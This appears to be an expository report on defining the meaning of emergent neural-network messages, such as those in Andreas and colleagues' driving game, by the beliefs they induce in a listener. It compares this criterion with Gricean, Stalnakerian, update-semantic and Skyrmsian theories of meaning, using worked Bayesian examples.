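# Defining what a model's message means by the beliefs it induces in a listener

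## Messages, listeners and beliefs

Neural networks trained to work together often communicate by exchanging vectors (lists of numbers) whose meanings nobody chose. One proposal for assigning them meanings is the belief-induction criterion, under which a vector means the same as an English sentence when both would lead a listener to the same belief. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) proposed this criterion in *Translating Neuralese*, where one of their examples was a small driving game.

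Two cars, each controlled by a neural network, drive on a road map drawn on an eight-by-eight grid. Each has to get from a start square to a goal square, and neither can see the other. At every step, a car moves forward, moves back, turns left, turns right or waits, and sends the other car a vector of 64 numbers. Training rewards the pair for reaching their goals without colliding. It adjusts the vectors along with the driving, so the networks develop their own code. Andreas and colleagues called such a code "neuralese".

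The cars usually get where they are going, but it is harder to tell how the code helps them, because more than one scheme would work. The cars might report their exact coordinates at every step, or only announce when they enter and leave the intersection. Watching them drive will not always show which scheme they use, because a car may well wait whether it is told the other car's exact position or is told only that the intersection is occupied.

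A car in the middle of the intersection sends a single vector. We could reasonably translate it into English as "in the intersection", as a pair of coordinates, or perhaps as "wait", since the other car waits. What would make one of these translations right and the others wrong?

Ordinary machine translation offers little help because it learns from parallel texts, which give the same content in two languages, and there are no bilingual speakers of English and neuralese to write them. Andreas and colleagues had people play the game using messages of one to three words, but a person and a network in the same position may choose to communicate different things. Their slides for the paper show the phrase "In the intersection" beside a message describing a move from one pair of coordinates to another. A car in the same position could send either message, even though their meanings differ.

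The problem now extends beyond toy cars to language models. In *Beyond Tokens*, Liu (2026) surveyed eighteen methods by which these models pass each other internal vectors instead of text. Part of the appeal is capacity. By Liu's figures, one word-piece of text carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while a single internal vector has room for more than 40,000, though the receiving model may not use all of that room. *J-Comm* (2026) describes a recent version in which one model reasons in vectors and a second model receives a selection of them and writes the answer. Liu lists the opacity of such channels to humans as a drawback.

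### Signalling games, policies and activations

The signalling game is a simpler relative of the driving game. The philosopher David Lewis introduced it in 1969, and Skyrms (2008) gives a plain account in *Signals*. The game has two players, a sender and a receiver. The state of the world is chosen at random. The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver observes the signal, but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one correct act, and both players gain when the receiver picks it.

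With two states, two signals and two acts, two codes work perfectly. The sender can use signal A for the first state and B for the second, or the other way round, as long as the receiver interprets them accordingly. Skyrms concludes that the signals have no intrinsic meaning and that any meaning they acquire is purely conventional. The driving game is more complicated, since both cars send and receive, a game lasts many steps, and the signals are vectors instead of items from a short list, but the same conclusion applies. We can't tell what a message means from its 64 numbers alone, because a different vector could have served the same purpose.

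What matters is how the players produce and respond to the signals, and the term for this is a *policy*. In the driving game a policy consists of two sets of probabilities. One gives the chance that a player sends each possible message, given what it observes. The other gives the chance that it takes each possible action, given what it observes and the message it has received. Andreas and colleagues assume that both cars share one policy, and they remark that these probabilities may be viewed as defining a language: they specify how a speaker generates messages and how a listener responds. (The real network also carries a memory from step to step, so its messages can depend on more than the current view.)

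We can also apply the idea of a message inside a single network. A language model processes text in layers, each of which takes in vectors and passes new ones on. An *activation* is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one position in its input. Nobody designed activations as messages, but later layers have to work from what earlier layers produce, so we can ask the same questions about an activation as about the cars' vectors. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English and then try to rebuild them from the description, depend on treating activations in roughly this way.

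### How a message changes a belief

"Belief" here has a thin, technical sense. It is a probability distribution: a list of the states the speaker might be in, with a probability for each. Nothing in this requires a mental life, and Skyrms notes that signalling games apply equally where no plausible account of one is available. The listener's distribution before the message arrives is the *prior*. The distribution afterwards is the *posterior*, and Bayes' rule gives the step from one to the other:

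$$p(x \mid z) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\,p(x)}{\sum_{x'} p(z \mid x')\,p(x')}$$

Here *x* is a state of the speaker and *z* is the message. The formula multiplies the prior probability of each state by the chance that a speaker in that state would send this message, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one.

As an invented example, suppose the other car can be in one of three places and has only a few vectors to choose from. One of these vectors arrives.

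| Where the other car is | Prior | Chance of sending this vector there | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the intersection | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Next to it | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Farther away | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.20, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Before the message, the listener thought the other car was most likely far off. Now it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the car being at the intersection.

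To translate the vector one needs some way of comparing this posterior with the one an English phrase would produce. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If "at the crossing" would leave the same listener with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the divergence of the vector's posterior from that distribution is about 0.04 bits, so the two messages induce nearly the same beliefs. A phrase like "hello", which a car might send from anywhere, would leave the prior unchanged, and the divergence of the vector's posterior from the prior is about 1.28 bits. Measured from the prior to the posterior instead, the second figure is about 1.56 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday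 sense.

Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how far it shifts probabilities from their prior values, and he distinguishes information about the state the sender has observed from information about the act the receiver will take. Both can be at their maximum even when the players fail every time. If the receiver reliably responds to each signal with the wrong act, an onlooker who knows both players' habits can still infer the state and the act perfectly from the signal. So we can't learn what a signal means from the amount of information it carries.

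The table also describes an ideal listener, who knows exactly how often the speaker sends each message and from where. Andreas and colleagues acknowledge that neither people nor trained agents generally compute such a posterior explicitly. They rely on earlier findings that both can be modelled as if they did. A listener with a different prior, or a poor grasp of the speaker's habits, would form a different belief from the same vector.

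### Three questions about one vector

It is easy to run together several things one might want to know about the vector from the intersection.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) distinguishes a semantic theory, which states what symbols mean, from a metasemantic theory, which explains which facts give them those meanings. The entry compares this to the difference between describing a community's table manners, as an anthropologist might, and explaining how those manners came to govern the community. For the cars, a semantic theory would list what each message means. A metasemantic theory would explain what it is about the training, the driving or the listener that makes the list correct. The entry quotes Lewis's warning that "only confusion comes of mixing" a closely related pair of topics.

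We can ask whether two messages mean the *same* thing without deciding what sort of thing a meaning is. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) thought that a theory of meaning could confine itself to sameness of meaning and the related notion of truth by virtue of meaning, and might well abandon meanings themselves as "obscure intermediary entities". He still found it far from clear what makes two expressions synonymous. But the narrower question suits neuralese, because a translator needs to know whether a vector and a phrase match, and a good rule for matching them would be useful even to someone with no opinion on what meanings are. The belief-induction criterion is primarily such a rule.

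Finding out what a message means is a separate problem from defining what it means. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to derive Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from them. He was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?" and made clear that this was not a real-life task of discovery. Researchers with a log of driving games do face such a task. Suppose that, in the log, the network sends a certain vector only when its car is in the intersection. This is good evidence about when the network sends the vector, but it is evidence that the vector means "in the intersection" only given a rule for when two messages mean the same thing. More games cannot show that the rule is right. A short or unrepresentative log can also produce a bad translation, which would be no reason to doubt the rule.

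### What the belief is about

The proposal is also somewhat ambiguous about what the listener's belief is about. In their abstract, Andreas and colleagues write of messages that induce the same belief about the world, but the rule they define compares beliefs about the speaker's state. When they explain why they want translations, they mention helping people to form true beliefs about a system's "computational processes and representational abstractions".

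In the driving game, the speaker's state nearly matches the world, because each car observes the map and its own true position, orientation and goal. The two would differ if a faulty sensor made a car register that it was at the intersection when it was one square short. A listener would then form a true belief by taking the car's message as a report of what it registered, but a false one by taking it as a report of where the car is.

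The belief a message induces in a listener does not reveal how the speaker computed the message. Two networks could send identical vectors in identical situations even if one works out its coordinates and checks them against the position of the intersection, while the other has in effect memorised a table of views and responses. Their matching messages would induce the same belief about the speaker's position, so a translation that preserves this belief would be the same for both networks and would not distinguish them.

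The same differences arise with a language model's activations. Suppose a model reads a message stating that a certain bridge is closed, and someone translates one of its activations as "the bridge is closed". A listener might conclude that the bridge is closed, only that the model has read that it is, or also that this information is shaping the answer the model is about to give. Any of these conclusions can be false while another is true, because the message the model read may be mistaken and the model may carry the information without using it. Someone checking what a model is doing often most needs the conclusion about its computation, which a belief about the bridge does least to support.

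### Four families of answer

This report groups accounts of what gives a message its meaning into four families. Accounts based on induced belief hold that the vector from the intersection gets its meaning from what a listener comes to believe on receiving it. Accounts based on use look to what speakers and listeners do with the vector, including the other car's waiting, or to the rules that govern what they do. Accounts based on reference start with what a message stands for, such as a particular car or square, and how that affects whether the message is true. Causal accounts trace the meaning back to whatever brought the message into use, much as Saul Kripke, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, traced a name back to an original act of naming and the chain of speakers who passed it on.

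## Meaning as an effect on a hearer's beliefs

Philosophers explained meaning by its effects on hearers decades before anyone trained two networks to exchange vectors. They disagreed about whether the effect that matters is the belief a speaker intends to produce, the change that a language's conventions attach to a sentence, or the belief that the evidence supports, regardless of what anyone intended. They also disagreed about whether the hearer is a particular person or an idealised reasoner. These choices determine how far the theories apply to a message whose sender may have no intentions.

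### Grice's intentions

The best-known version comes from Grice's *Meaning* (1957), which distinguishes *natural* from *non-natural* meaning and sets out to explain the non-natural kind. Spots mean measles in the natural sense, so if they really mean measles, the patient has measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean in the non-natural sense that the bus is full, and they still mean this if the conductor rang by mistake. We can also conclude from the rings that somebody meant something by them, which we can't conclude from the spots.

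Grice considers a causal explanation of meaning, taken roughly from the philosopher C. L. Stevenson. On this account, a sign has meaning if a certain attitude, such as a belief, tends to make speakers use it, and if the sign tends to produce that attitude in an audience, with both tendencies resulting from conditioning in communication. Of the older theories, this one is closest to the belief-induction criterion because it defines meaning only by a sign's causes and effects, so Grice's objections to it matter here.

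People who expect to go to a dance often put on a tail coat, and anyone who sees them may well guess where they are going. The coat therefore has both tendencies, but putting it on is not a way of saying that one is going to a dance. Stevenson's clause about communication would exclude the coat, but Grice thought the clause made the theory circular because it takes communication for granted. Grice also gave the example of the sentence "Jones is an athlete", which tends to make hearers believe that Jones is tall, although it doesn't mean that he is. Stevenson appealed to a rule of language that permits us to speak of athletes who are not tall. Grice asked why the rule permits this, and the only answer he could see was that the phrase makes sense, so the explanation again relies on meaning.

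Grice explained meaning by intentions instead of tendencies. Intending an act to produce a belief is not enough to mean something by it. A man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder, so that the detective will suspect B, does not mean by this that B is the murderer. Grice thought it was still not enough if the person also intends the audience to recognise that intention. When Herod presented Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intended her to believe that John was dead and no doubt intended her to see that he intended it. In Grice's view, Herod was openly letting her know that John was dead, which falls short of telling her.

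Grice found the missing condition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A photograph of a man's wife being too familiar with someone else will make the husband suspicious even if he finds it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will do so only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him and not as a doodle. Grice therefore required that the speaker intend to produce an effect in an audience "by means of the recognition of this intention".

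On this account, meaning depends on the belief the speaker intends to produce in their audience, whether or not the audience comes to hold it. A lie has meaning in the same way as a sincere remark, because the liar also intends the hearer to form a belief by recognising that intention. The account also handles the athlete example. Most people who call Jones an athlete don't intend to affect anyone's beliefs about Jones's height. A speaker might hope that the hearer will also draw a conclusion about height, but Grice counted only the primary intention towards meaning, and this further step depends on what the hearer thinks about athletes.

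A later theory by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, described in *Conversational Implicatures* (Unger and Buschmeier, 2025), drops the condition that excludes Herod. In this theory, a communicator has two layered intentions. The first is to make some assumptions more *manifest* to the audience, which means more likely to come to mind and be accepted as true. The second is to make the first intention obvious to both parties. The audience doesn't have to be persuaded by recognizing the intention, so by these definitions Herod does communicate that John is dead. The belief-induction criterion moves even further from Grice. A rule that compares only beliefs about John would count the head and the words "John is dead" as equivalent, because both would leave Salome with much the same belief about him. Grice would object that this treats a piece of evidence as a statement.

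### Objections and revisions

Searle (1965), in *What is a speech act?*, accepted much of Grice's analysis but objected that it leaves out what the words mean. He imagined an American soldier, captured by Italian troops in the Second World War, who wants them to believe that he is a German officer. The only German he knows is a line from a poem he learned at school, "Kennst du das Land, wo die Zitronen blühen?", and he recites it hoping that his captors know too little German to understand it. He intends them to believe that he is a German officer by recognising that this is what he is trying to tell them, so he seems to satisfy Grice's definition. But the line asks whether one knows the land where the lemon trees bloom, and Searle found it plainly false that the soldier means anything else by it. He therefore added the condition that, in literal speech, the speaker must intend hearers to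 recognise the effect he is aiming for because the rules for the words he uses connect those words with that effect.

Grice can reply without appealing to the community's rules. The Open University's teaching material suggests that he could require only that the speaker's intention agree with what the speaker *thinks* the sentence means. The soldier doesn't think the line means that he is a German officer, so he would not mean that by saying it. The same material offers a weaker option, on which the intention need only agree with what the speaker thinks the audience takes the sentence to mean. That seems too weak, because the soldier is counting on his captors to take the line to mean that he is a German officer.

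Searle's case is also awkward for accounts that define meaning by the belief a hearer actually forms. If the trick works, the captors believe that the soldier is a German officer. An ideal listener who knew only how German speakers use the line would take it as a question about lemon trees. One who also knew the soldier's habits would conclude that he is an American who speaks very little German. The same sounds induce all three beliefs, so defining meaning as an induced belief isn't enough to pick out the one about lemon trees. We also have to specify a listener who interprets the line by German conventions, which largely concedes Searle's point that meaning depends partly on convention.

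Commands raise a different difficulty, because the point of a command is usually to get something done. Grice's general definition allows for this by speaking of "some effect" instead of a belief. A man who wants a greedy visitor to leave might throw a banknote out of the window, which would work without meaning anything. If he points at the door instead, he does mean something, because he intends the visitor to leave partly because the visitor recognises what he wants. Grice added that the effect must be more or less within the hearer's control. If someone always blushed on recognising a special grunt, that would not make the grunt mean anything, because the recognition would cause the blush without being a reason for it.

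Cases where the hearer already believes the content are harder for the account to explain. An exam candidate who gives the date of the battle of Waterloo means it, but is not trying to make the examiner believe it. Grice elaborated his theory in papers from 1968 onwards, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* lists. In his revised account, someone who makes a statement intends the hearer to think that *the speaker* believes it, and someone who gives a command intends the hearer to form an intention to act. This covers the exam, because the examiner may well not know what the candidate believes.

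The revision also brings Grice's account closer than his 1957 version to the rule Andreas and colleagues use for neuralese, because the belief it requires is now about the speaker. In their rule, though, the speaker's state is a car's situation rather than a state of mind. The revision still leaves some problem cases. When a child finally admits to breaking a window, for example, the parent may already know both that the child did it and that the child knows it.

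### Changing what a conversation takes for granted

The child's admission does change something, because parent and child can no longer carry on as if the matter were open. Robert Stalnaker's 1978 paper "Assertion" was about such changes. He represented what the participants in a conversation take for granted as a set of possible worlds, the *context set*, which contains every world they still treat as possibly the actual one. According to the passages quoted in Sider's *Stalnaker on Assertion*, an assertion removes from this set all the worlds incompatible with what the speaker said, provided that nobody objects. Looking back on the paper in *Assertion Revisited*, Stalnaker called an assertion a proposal to exclude those worlds. Suppose another car might be in the intersection, next to it, or farther away. Saying "it isn't in the intersection" is then a proposal to continue with only the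 other two possibilities.

The context set does not have to match anyone's private beliefs. Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) defines a proposition as common ground when everyone in the group accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, and believing it is only the simplest reason. Two people may keep calling someone "the man drinking a martini" when both know that his glass contains mineral water, because the phrase is a convenient way to identify him.

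On this account, a speaker can assert something the hearer already believes, as long as the belief is not yet common ground. If it is already common ground, the assertion breaks Stalnaker's principle that an assertion should be true in some but not all of the worlds in the context set. A liar proposes that the others accept something false, but Stalnaker remarks that even a liar has to believe that the information needed to interpret his lies will really be shared.

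He also separates what an assertion proposes from what people learn from the fact that someone made it. He calls an utterance a manifest event, like a power cut that everyone in the room notices. Even a listener who can't be persuaded will come to believe that someone has spoken. If the speaker is hoarse, listeners may conclude that he has a cold, but the assertion did not propose that. Bayes' rule, as applied to the driving game, does not separate the two. The posterior includes everything that a listener can infer about the sender's state from the arrival of a vector.

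Stalnaker can make the separation because his account starts with sentences that already have a content. The interesting case for neuralese is a hearer who is unsure what the content is. Suppose a policeman tells a driver that his licence requires glasses. The driver says "I've got contacts," and the policeman, thinking he means acquaintances, replies that he doesn't care who the driver knows. To describe such cases, Stalnaker considers possible worlds in which the words have different meanings, and asks whether the utterance is true in each world, given the meaning it has there. The worlds where it is true make up the *diagonal proposition*. Someone who trusts a speaker without knowing the code learns roughly that the message is true, whatever it means. A person who intercepts a vector from a well-functioning car begins in the same position, uncertain about both the car and the code.

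Stalnaker wanted to use the beliefs and intentions of the people talking to explain how contexts change. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he complained that Lewis's picture of conversation as a game with a scoreboard was too rule-governed to fit Grice's programme. In his account, a speaker therefore proposes to real participants a change to the context, although Stalnaker idealises them as having consistent beliefs and perfect access to what they believe.

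Frank Veltman went further and identified the meaning of a sentence with the change itself. According to Veltman, in *Defaults in Update Semantics*, you know what a sentence means if you know how it changes the information state of anyone who accepts it. A meaning is therefore a function that takes one information state and returns another. In his simplest system a state σ is a set of possible worlds, and the result of accepting a sentence φ in that state is σ[φ]. Two of the rules are:

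$$\sigma[\neg\varphi] = \sigma \setminus \sigma[\varphi]$$

$$\sigma[\text{might } \varphi] = \begin{cases}\sigma & \text{if } \sigma[\varphi] \neq \emptyset\\ \emptyset & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rule for "not" removes the worlds in which φ would hold. The rule for "might" is a test. If all three positions are still open, the hearer should agree that the car might be in the intersection, and agreeing leaves the state unchanged. Once the hearer has learned that the car is not there, the same sentence produces the empty set, which represents a contradiction, and the hearer should reject the sentence. Veltman observes that there are no "might" worlds to point to, because what might be true depends on what one knows.

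Since the meaning is the whole function, it also covers a hearer who already accepts a sentence, for whom the function returns the same state. One hearer's change of mind is therefore not enough to identify a meaning. For example, while all three positions are open, "it might be in the intersection" and a cough both leave the hearer's beliefs unchanged. They differ only for a hearer who has ruled the intersection out. The belief-induction criterion allows for such coincidences by requiring that two messages with the same meaning induce the same belief in every context where they are used.

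Veltman describes an ideal hearer, whose state changes as the conventions of language require. He calls his notions normative, meaning that a person in a given state *has to* accept certain sentences, and anyone who refuses breaks the conventions for words like "not" and "might". Whether a sentence is acceptable has little to do with whether it is true, so a lie changes the state of a hearer who accepts it exactly as a sincere statement would. The system does not cover commands.

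### Content as a change in probabilities

Skyrms starts without assuming that speakers have purposes or that a language already exists. He disagrees with Grice, holding that all meaning is natural and that Grice's examples show a difference between conventional and non-conventional meaning. He counts conventions as natural too, because evolution and learning produce them.

He wanted a definition of a signal's content that would generalise the idea of a proposition as a set of possible worlds. The definition in his 2010 book is a list with one entry for each state, showing how far the signal changes that state's probability:

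$$\left\langle \log_2\frac{p(x_1\mid z)}{p(x_1)},\; \log_2\frac{p(x_2\mid z)}{p(x_2)},\; \ldots \right\rangle$$

In the earlier example, a vector changed the probabilities of the other car's three possible positions from 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Its content is therefore approximately ⟨2, −1, −3.3⟩. If we multiply each entry by the new probability of its state and add the results, we get 1.28 bits, the divergence of the posterior from the prior. The amount of information is thus a weighted average of the entries, and signals with very different contents can carry the same amount. When a signal rules out a state, that state's entry is minus infinity, and the remaining states form an ordinary proposition.

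The probabilities come from the game itself, from how often each state occurs and how often the sender uses each signal in that state. The change is actual in the sense that the statistics support it, but nobody has to intend it, and no particular hearer has to undergo it. Isaac (2018) defends a similar list of numbers as an adequate theory of information content, which he equates with natural meaning.

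The main objection is that a message with this kind of content can never be false. Suppose that out of every hundred times a certain vector is sent, the car is in the intersection ninety-eight times and, because of a fault, somewhere else twice. We would like to say that the vector means "in the intersection" and that two of the messages were false. But on Skyrms's definition, the vector only makes it much more probable that the car is in the intersection, and it did that all hundred times. More faults would weaken the content without making any message false. With no faults, the vector would rule out every other place, but it still could never be false. Critics have concluded that changes in probability are not propositional content as we normally understand it.

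A defender can reply that a translator doesn't need false messages. A listener who assigns a probability of 0.98 to the intersection has already allowed for the two misses, and a phrase that induces the same probability will serve just as well. A defender could instead define a signal's content as the information it *would* carry at the nearest equilibrium where the sender uses a different signal for each state. The two stray messages would then be false, since at that equilibrium the sender would use the vector only for the intersection. But applying this definition requires knowing what process is shaping the code and which equilibrium is nearest, which is difficult outside simple models.

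Habitual lying makes the problem worse. Suppose a driver says "in the intersection" only when he is far away from it. A listener who knows this habit will conclude that he is far away, and on the statistical account the phrase conveys that. On Grice's account, the driver means that he is in the intersection and is trying to deceive. Skyrms's basic game avoids such cases by giving sender and receiver the same interests, and the cars also share a goal.

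### Listeners who reason about speakers

The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, restores the speaker's purposes as part of a calculation. Unger and Buschmeier describe the framework as a Bayesian treatment of broadly Gricean ideas, which started with simple reference games and now extends to more complex exchanges. In its standard form it has a literal listener, a speaker and a pragmatic listener:

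$$L_0(x\mid u) \propto t(u,x)\,p(x)$$

$$S_1(u\mid x) \propto \exp\bigl(\alpha\,[\log L_0(x\mid u) - C(u)]\bigr)$$

$$L_1(x\mid u) \propto S_1(u\mid x)\,p(x)$$

Here *x* is a state, *u* is an utterance, and ∝ means rescaling the results to add up to 1. The literal listener knows only when each utterance is true. The value of *t* is 1 if *u* is true in *x* and 0 if it is false. The speaker scores each utterance by how well it would lead the literal listener to the right state, minus a penalty *C* for longer or harder utterances, and *α* sets how strongly the speaker favours the highest-scoring one. The pragmatic listener assumes that speakers choose this way and reasons backwards from the utterance to the state.

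Suppose a driver can say "in the intersection", "far away" or "nearby", and "nearby" is true both in the intersection and next to it. With the same priors as before, no costs and *α* equal to 1, hearing "nearby" has these effects:

| Where the other car is | Prior | Literal listener | Chance that the speaker says "nearby" | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the intersection | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
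| Next to it | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Farther away | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener reasons that a driver in the intersection would probably have said so. "Nearby" has the same truth conditions for both listeners but leaves them with quite different beliefs, so anyone who translates by induced belief has to choose a listener. Both are ideal reasoners meant to approximate real ones. Convention supplies the truth conditions, and the pragmatic listener infers the rest from the speaker's aim. This speaker never lies, since a false utterance has a probability of zero. Modeling a liar or someone giving orders would require giving the speaker a different aim.

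Inferences like this one also make it harder to say where a speaker's meaning stops. In an example from Unger and Buschmeier, Peter offers Mary coffee, and she answers that she doesn't want energizing drinks at this time of day. She clearly means she doesn't want coffee. Peter might also infer that she doesn't want cola, or even tea, but he has less reason to think she intended the inference about cola, and less still for tea. Sperber and Wilson treat this as a matter of degree, so the sharp distinction Grice wanted between "athlete" and "tall" may only be a clear case of a gradual difference.

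A 64-number vector has no table of truth conditions, so we can't take the model's first step. If we skip it and replace the speaker in the third formula with a record of how often a network sends each vector in each state, we get exactly the posterior of the driving game. The mathematics still works, but it no longer represents the speaker's reason for choosing that message.

### Messages without intentions

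It is debatable whether large language models have intentions, but there is much less reason to think that the small driving networks do, or that one layer of a network intends anything by the activation it passes to the next. A car that receives a vector can respond to it without recognising that anyone meant anything by it. By Grice's test, then, the vector is like the photograph, and an engineer who uses a log to interpret it is doing what a doctor does with spots. It would follow that the vector can't mean that the car is in the intersection when the car is somewhere else.

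Grice discussed a milder version of this problem. When a traffic light changes to red, the change means that the traffic is to stop, but it would be very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the local authority, meant this by the change. Grice thought that there was still some reference to someone's intentions, which is plausible for traffic lights because people decided what red would be for. The researchers who trained the cars chose a reward and a channel, but nobody decided what any of the vectors would be for.

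Without intentions, we also lose Grice's way of separating what a message means from what else a listener can infer from it. If cars usually reach the intersection on their third move, a vector sent from there is evidence about both the time and the place. A human driver who says "in the intersection" means the place. The statistics don't show which one the vector means, though maps with longer and shorter approaches might separate the two. Similarly, the order "Wait" and the statement "I'm in the intersection" can induce the same belief about the sender's position. Grice could distinguish them by the effect the speaker intended.

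The speaker's intention also determined the audience. For a vector, the theorist has to choose a listener, and Searle's example of the soldier shows how much that choice can matter. A history of successful use might partly replace intention. Lewis's conventions and the theories of Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan all rely on histories of some kind.

Dropping intention also changes the treatment of English. The rule of Andreas and colleagues interprets a human player's phrase the same way it interprets a vector, by the states in which players send it. It therefore treats "in the intersection" as evidence of where the player is. As long as players say where they are, this evidence matches what the phrase means. But if players typed "hello" only on their starting squares, the rule would match "hello" with a vector that cars send only from their own starting squares. A listener would learn something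 true from that translation, even though "hello" does not mean "I am at the start".

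## Sameness of meaning as sameness of induced belief

To match a phrase like "hello" with a vector, a translator needs something the two have in common. Andreas and colleagues use the belief each one induces in a listener. They define that belief for a single context, score how closely another message reproduces it across contexts, and choose the candidate with the best score as the translation.

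### The belief in one context

Call the speaker *a* and the listener *b*. The speaker observes a state $x_a$ and sends a message $z_a$. The listener has its own observation, $x_b$, which is the context for the message. The belief distribution, written β, is:

$$\beta(z_a, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z_a, x_b) = \frac{p(z_a \mid x_a)\,p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} p(z_a \mid x_a')\,p(x_a', x_b)}$$

This is Bayes' rule with the listener's observation added. The term $p(z_a \mid x_a)$ comes from the speaker's policy. The term $p(x_a, x_b)$ is the chance that the two players make this pair of observations, which depends on the game and not on the messages.

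The policy term leaves out $x_b$ because the speaker cannot see it. Context therefore affects β only by changing how likely each speaker state was before the message arrived. Suppose a speaker has three possible states and sends a vector *z* with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in each of the others. After receiving *z*, a listener who thought the three states equally likely will give state 1 a probability of 0.82. A listener whose own observation made state 1 unlikely, with a prior of 0.10 against 0.45 for each of the others, will give it a probability of only 0.50.

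### Comparing messages across contexts

Two messages might induce the same belief in one context by accident. For a message *z* and a candidate translation *z′*, the score *q* therefore averages the divergence between their beliefs over contexts:

$$q(z,z') = \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta(z,X_b)\,\|\,\beta(z',X_b)) \mid z,z'\bigr] = \sum_{x_a,x_b} p(x_a,x_b \mid z,z')\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta(z,x_b)\,\|\,\beta(z',x_b))$$

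Andreas and colleagues call *q* a measure of quality, but a high score means a poor translation. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average, and the capital $X_b$ shows that the context varies. The condition on *z* and *z′* determines how much each context counts. A context counts for more if its likely speaker states would often lead the network to send *z* and a person, placed separately in the same state, to say *z′*.

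The formula compares beliefs within each context before averaging. An example in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) shows why this order matters. One agent always announces truthfully which of two moves it will make. The payoffs change randomly every round, and the other agent uses both the announcement and the payoffs to pick its best reply. Over many rounds, the second agent makes each of its moves about half the time after either announcement. A measure that pools the rounds therefore shows no influence of the messages on its moves, even though it uses every message. Pooling beliefs before comparing them could similarly hide a difference between two messages.

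Andreas and colleagues describe *q* as measuring how often *z′* induces the same belief as *z* "in contexts where z is likely to be used". The formula is a little more lenient, because it weights contexts by how likely *both* messages are. If people rarely use a phrase in some of the contexts where the network sends *z*, the formula removes most of the penalty for the phrase being misleading there. Conditioning on *z* alone would fit the description better.

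### Choosing a translation

To translate a robot's message $z_r$, the rule tries every human message $z_h$ and keeps the one with the lowest score. Translation in the other direction works the same way:

$$\mathrm{tr}(z_r) = \arg\min_{z_h} q(z_r, z_h) \qquad \mathrm{tr}(z_h) = \arg\min_{z_r} q(z_h, z_r)$$

Suppose the people playing the three-state game have just two words, A and B, and the three states are equally likely.

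| State | Chance of *z* | Chance of A | Chance of B | Belief after *z* | Belief after A | Belief after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

With only one context, *q* is just the divergence between two beliefs. For A it is

$$0.818\,\ln\frac{0.818}{0.667} + 2 \times 0.091\,\ln\frac{0.091}{0.167} \approx 0.057 \text{ nats}$$

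A nat, the unit used with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits. The same sum for B gives about 0.585 nats, so belief matching translates *z* as A.

A more conventional method would choose the word most likely to accompany *z*. If the network has just sent *z*, a person in the same state would say B with probability 0.82 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.95, or about 0.83, and A with probability 0.17. This method picks B, because people say B most of the time in every state. But hearing B makes state 1 slightly less likely, while *z* makes it much more likely. People rarely say A, but when they do, they are usually in state 1.

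The result still holds when we add the listener who thought state 1 unlikely, for whom the divergences are 0.080 for A and 0.581 for B. If the two contexts are equally common, *q* is 0.063 for A and 0.584 for B. The average for A is closer to the first context's divergence because *z* and A both come mostly from state 1, which is more common in that context.

The slides for the paper illustrate the same problem with ordinary English. In Andreas and colleagues' example, some speakers who are shown a mathematical formula answer "not sure" or "dunno", while another answers "yes". Matching replies by how often they occur in the same situation could lead to translating "not sure" as "yes".

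In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) applied unsupervised machine translation to codes that agents had developed in referential games, where a speaker has to identify a target for a listener. They described this as the first attempt they knew of to translate such codes without parallel data. Andreas, Dragan and Klein had no parallel data either, but their method needs people and networks to face the same states, because those states connect the two languages.

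### Finding a strategy that few people use

People playing the same game don't all talk the same way. Some drivers may report exact positions, while most just say when they are crossing. Andreas and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that belief matching can still find the people whose strategy mirrors the network's, however few they are.

The proposition assumes one robot policy and several human strategies whose messages are *disjoint*, so that if one strategy ever uses a message, the others give it a probability of zero. It also assumes that the messages of one strategy match the robot's with a *q* of zero, and that the messages of every other strategy score above zero. The rule then translates every robot message into a message from the matching strategy and ignores the rest. (Read literally, the proposition requires a score of zero for *all* the messages in the matching strategy, which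 would make them all synonyms. It is enough for each vector to have one perfect match.)

The result holds because a strategy's frequency cancels out of Bayes' rule. If one player in a hundred follows a strategy, each of its messages appears in the pooled data with a hundredth of its usual probability in every state. This factor is in both the numerator and the denominator of β, so the belief stays the same. But the chance that a message accompanies *z* falls a hundredfold, so the conventional method would almost certainly pass over it.

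The cancellation works only if the share of players who follow the strategy is the same in every state. If players adopt it mainly near the intersection, even a vague phrase that the strategy produces is evidence that the speaker is near the intersection.
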